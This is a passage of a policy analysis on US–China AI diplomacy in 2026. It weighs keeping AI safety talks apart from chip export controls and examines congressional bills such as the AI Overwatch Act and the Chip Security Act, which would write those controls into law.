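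Keeping the safety talks separate from chip controls also protects the talks when relations worsen. The presidents could discuss military AI three days after the remote-access rule because neither had made the discussion conditional on chips. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the dispute over the new rules apart from the trade truce, and Beijing seems to have treated the safety talks the same way.

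Even so, circumstances probably explain part of the silence on controls. Chan thinks Beijing has grown more comfortable with the existing restrictions as its own chip industry improves. He also says that Trump's belief in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks on AI. If so, the chip controls, though not discussed, helped the talks by making the Americans feel secure. The consultant Paul Triolo suspects that Beijing used the September summit to seek assurances against new controls, though the official summaries don't mention this.

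### The case for using the lever

The objection to separation is that it has produced only agreements with very limited obligations. Neither an incident channel nor a statement about human control requires a company to train a smaller model or let in an inspector. Chan considers "a grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

At a forum in Hong Kong soon after Amodei's November essay, Chinese experts opposed slowing AI down. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came first. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but no limit on progress. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that the speakers still favoured working with the United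 States on safety.

China seems willing to discuss incident reports and standards for their own sake, so agreements on those may not need compute restrictions as a lever. It probably wouldn't limit the size or speed of its AI development without getting something large in return, and access to compute is one of the few large things the United States can offer. That offer loses value as Chinese chip factories improve, and if the United States waits too long to make it, China will no longer need it.

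But Washington would also have to accept limits. China has no reason to restrain its developers in exchange for chips it wouldn't be allowed to use to catch up, while American companies carry on as before. The Trump administration's opposition to regulation is therefore as much of an obstacle as Beijing's. Until an American government wants such an agreement, it can't use export controls to get one, however carefully it maintains them.

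However, leaving chips out of today's safety talks in Geneva or New York doesn't stop the United States from offering to relax its controls later. It would lose that bargaining power by trading the controls for minerals or failing to enforce them. The two governments could go on discussing incidents without mentioning chips, while the United States keeps its most important controls for a harder negotiation that may or may not come.

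The way the two governments have organised their talks makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from bargaining over export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Officials prepared the November round there too. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent lead both the AI and the trade talks. At the next meeting, either could propose that China report AI incidents promptly if the United States keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended, and the other would have the authority to accept.

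## Laws that would make controls harder to trade

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent can offer to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended because nobody outside the executive branch has to agree. BIS suspended the rule by publishing a notice and can extend the suspension the same way in January. If Congress had written the rule into a statute, the president would need both chambers to vote to remove it, usually with the support of 60 of the 100 senators. Tom's Hardware points out that every American chip control since October 2022 has been a BIS rule, which any administration can loosen on its own.

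By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put some controls into law by attaching three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to keep track of chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would cover chipmaking tools.

### What a law adds to a promise

A president bound by a statute can truthfully tell Chinese negotiators that he cannot give them what they want. In the earlier worked example, a rival that had seen one concession put the chance of another at 50 percent and built a new chokepoint. Suppose each concession also needs a vote in Congress, and Congress agrees three times in ten. The rival's chance of success falls to 15 percent and its expected gain to 6, less than the cost of 10, so it does not build the chokepoint.

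With those invented figures, a law deters the rival from building a chokepoint as long as Congress would approve fewer than half of the concessions. But the rival loses only 1 by using a chokepoint that already exists, so Congress would have to refuse more than 95 percent of the time to deter its use. China could still withhold rare earths in the hope that car plant closures would lead Congress, as well as the president, to concede.

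A law that makes controls harder for the president to lift also weakens the assurance that they will be lifted if the other country complies, as Pauly argued about the 2017 sanctions on Russia. If only Congress can lift a control, the president's offer to lift it is less credible.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

In 2025, Congress came close to passing the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The text printed in the Congressional Record (U.S. Congress, 2025) also declared a policy of refusing export licences for chips that score 4,800 or more on TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, a threshold that Nvidia's H200 exceeds with a score of 15,832.

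The Senate passed its defence bill with the measure in it by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against the measure, with White House support. Eastland reported that Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million on the campaign. The compromise bill that negotiators released on 7 December 2025 left the measure out, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Trump approved sales of the H200 that same month.

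Senator Jim Banks says in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the H200 rule of January 2026 incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. The rule does protect American customers' supply, but BIS can drop that condition by notice. The rule also made it possible to sell a chip more than three times as powerful as the GAIN AI Act's limit.

Supporters of the 2026 chip bills tried a less direct route, attaching them to the defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but without comparable chip provisions. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost, not to the chip measures. Senior senators were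 by then putting all three chip bills into a package of amendments. In late November, the ban on the most powerful chips was still only part of a proposed Senate amendment, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and the scandal over Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive gave both parties a reason to act. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the leaders secured the last consent they needed, from Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed very little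 and that the final package could appear within days. Neither chamber had voted on it.

The White House had not endorsed the bills by November, but it had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act against Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Before Scott's approval became public, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. He expected some dealmaking first.

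### What the AI Overwatch Act would put into law

Lawmakers have written several versions of the AI Overwatch Act, and they limit the president in different ways.

| Version | Most advanced chips | Less advanced chips, such as the H200 | What Congress can do about a licence | When BIS may change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Same rules as other advanced chips | BIS may license after certifying several points | Block it by joint resolution within 30 days | 18 months after BIS's parent department submits a strategy |
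| Senate bill, April 2026 | Flat ban | BIS may license after certifying several points | Review it for 30 days | 24 months after the strategy |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Flat ban | BIS may license after certifying several points | Block it by joint resolution within 30 days | 24 months after the strategy |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) bars licences for data-centre chips that score 21,000 or more. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 scores 36,000, so BIS would have to refuse a licence for it. BIS could still license the H200, which scores below the limit.

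The limit drops to 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip for China that scored 20,000 or even matched the H200. The lower limit would guard against the erosion Schelling described.

BIS would have to send two congressional committees the buyer's name, the quantity and a set of certifications at least 30 days before approving a sale of any chip it could still license. One certification is that the sale will not harm America's advantage over China in total installed computing power. Hardly any sale could meet a strict reading of this, because every chip sold to China adds to the Chinese total, but an official who read it loosely could certify almost any sale. The certifications that Banks's office listed in July are narrower and concern American supply, chip factory capacity, existing rules on buyers and uses, and unauthorised remote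 access.

The April text would also cancel all existing licences for these chips on the day it became law. BIS would then have to refuse every new application until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, but an administration that wanted to sell H200s would have to write one first.

### A resolution or a ban

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), Congress could stop a licence only by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. The president can veto a joint resolution, and presumably would if his own Commerce Department had proposed the sale. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

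*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Congress that meets in January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take all the Democrats, up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Congress would also have to complete the override within the 30 days, and the Constitution gives the president ten of those, not counting Sundays, to consider the resolution.

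A statutory ban is harder for the president to overcome than a joint resolution against a sale. He can veto the resolution, and he needs just over a third of either chamber to sustain the veto. He can't make a banned sale without a new law, which a majority in either chamber or 41 senators can block.

Supporters say the House version borrows a tested procedure, which FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes as the oversight process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. But that process has since weakened. Congress could block a sale with a resolution that the president could not veto until the Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983. In 2019 Congress passed joint resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

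Brian Mast, the House bill's sponsor, also weakened the procedure in his June amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). His original bill guaranteed a resolution fast treatment in the Senate and priority in the House. The amendment dropped both guarantees, so party leaders could more easily let the 30 days run out.

Under Mast's bill, Congress could use a resolution only to block a licence that BIS had proposed to grant, not to approve one. The conservative activist Laura Loomer nonetheless warned in January that a Democratic House could use the procedure to "greenlight" chip sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

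The 30-day notice may matter more than the resolution. BIS listed Megaspeed and issued the remote-access rule only after the press and Congress began asking questions. A committee that knew the buyer and the quantity in advance could ask those questions before the chips shipped. But notice works only if members of Congress care, and they may lose interest once the scandal fades.

### Ways back to discretion

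The ban in the April text contains no presidential waiver and no expiry date, but BIS could redefine the banned chips 24 months after the Commerce Department submitted its strategy. A July news report, reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), said that senators had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. The report was probably referring to this 24-month period. If so, BIS could begin to loosen the ban after 18 months, but the ban would not lapse then. Eastland's description of a ban lasting "at least 18 months" fits this reading.

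If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the 18-month ban would end in late June 2028, or later if the period begins only with the strategy. Blackwell will be an old product by then, because Nvidia already sells a newer line, Vera Rubin. Bessent had raised the possibility of selling China the top chips after a delay, and the ban might amount to that delay.

Under the April text, BIS would have to consult Congress, update the strategy, find no adverse impact on national security and win a majority vote in a committee of several departments before changing a threshold. This would take longer than publishing a notice, and more officials would be formally responsible for the decision. But all of these officials work for the president, so the conditions would constrain a divided administration more than a united one.

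A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended that order several times while his officials negotiated with China. A chip ban would be somewhat harder to set aside, because exporters would take on delivery and legal risks by relying on a promise not to enforce the ban, which the next president could ignore. Chinese officials can still see from the TikTok case that an American law can become part of a trade negotiation.

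The executive branch is more likely to neglect such laws quietly than to refuse openly to enforce them. Congress can order BIS to reject a licence application, but smugglers do not apply for licences, and BIS now has fewer staff to look for them.

### What the Chip Security Act leaves to BIS

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them to China. The bill is meant to help curb smuggling and would not forbid any sale.

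The requirement has become looser. The version the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would also count, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. The department would have a year to impose the requirement, and the mechanism would have to work only "to the maximum extent practicable". Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, quotes this text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and objects that periodic inspections give a smuggler time to prepare. Nuclear inspectors come at random or at short notice for that reason.

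The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia belongs to the group, but Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That is Foster's account, and he has nothing in writing. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can locate the chips for American audits.

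An administration that wanted to please Beijing could obey the act by choosing scheduled inventories, or it could require location signals and ignore the warnings. Ignoring warnings would be harder to hide, because Nvidia and its customers would have records showing what officials had known. So the act could make weak enforcement more embarrassing, but would not prevent it.

### The cost of fixing a control in law

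The main objection to all these bills is that Congress corrects its mistakes slowly. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. Congress did not let the president move satellites back to the ordinary control list until January 2013.

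He fears the same for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Beijing was also holding back H200 imports then, so American restrictions are not the only reason for that growth. The comparison with satellites is also weaker for the most advanced chips, because European companies could already build satellites in 1998, while any competitor to Nvidia's best products would need TSMC's factories or comparable ones.

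The comparison works better for the lower limit. Nvidia's H100, first sold in 2022, scores more than three times the 4,800 that the April text allows for new products. As chips improve, that limit will cover ordinary models that China can make itself, and American companies will lose sales without denying China anything.

A control fixed by law is also hard to use in a safety agreement. Suppose in 2027 China offered to limit its largest training runs and admit inspectors if it could buy Blackwell chips. The president could promise the chips only if Congress changed the law, and Chinese leaders would have to judge whether Congress would do so.

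For an agreement that large, a vote in Congress might be worth the delay. The Obama administration made the 2015 Iran deal without congressional approval, and the next president withdrew from it. China would have more reason to trust an exchange that Congress had put into law, because a later president could not cancel it alone.

The delay would do more damage to small, quick arrangements. For example, officials could let a Chinese developer rent computing power month by month as long as it reports serious failures, but this works only if they can grant and withdraw access quickly. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act therefore matter more for such arrangements than the Blackwell ban. If the provisions require a licence, they would strengthen the uncertain legal basis of BIS's November rule and let officials attach safety conditions, which a flat prohibition would not allow.

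### Keeping a way out

One way for Congress to keep some flexibility without returning all of it to the president is to publish in advance the test for lifting a control. For instance, a law could let BIS license a class of chips once Chinese factories had sold a stated number of equivalent chips two years in a row. Companies and allies could then predict when a control would end, and relaxing it would look less like a concession. The test in the April text, no adverse impact on national security, does not achieve this because outsiders cannot check whether it has been met.

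A numerical test needs reliable numbers, but estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed more than threefold. Whoever chooses the estimate in effect decides whether the control ends. The House bill of December 2025 gave the assessment of Chinese chip production to the Director of National Intelligence. The April version made it part of the Commerce Department's strategy, in coordination with the director, so the department that grants the licences would also lead in measuring whether they are safe. Restoring the earlier arrangement would be a small change. Even with a published test, China could earn looser limits by subsidising Huawei, which is the flaw Rhodium Group saw in the sliding scale.

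Expiry dates force Congress to reconsider a control, but their effect on bargaining depends on what happens if nobody acts. If a ban lapses unless Congress renews it, China can wait, or save its threats over minerals for the months before the vote. If the ban continues until a review finds it unnecessary, China gains nothing by waiting, but Congress may leave an obsolete control in place, as it did with satellites. Continuing by default seems safer for a control on something as valuable as Blackwell chips, while automatic expiry makes more sense for the limit of 4,800 on new chips, which will quickly become outdated.

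Congress could also promise a quick vote, without amendments, on any request from the president to lift a ban as part of a named agreement. It has long used a similar procedure for trade agreements. Congress could then approve a safety deal in weeks instead of a year. The president could use the same procedure for a deal over soybeans, unless Congress limited it to agreements that reduce the danger the control is meant to address. Members would then have to judge whether a particular agreement met that condition.

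Finally, Congress, rather than the administration, could write the list of controls that cannot be traded in negotiations. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would be a first entry. A statutory list is harder to revise under pressure than one the White House publishes. But if the list were short, the administration could still trade H200 licences, additions to the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule. The talks over the truce that ends on 10 January are likely to depend on such measures.
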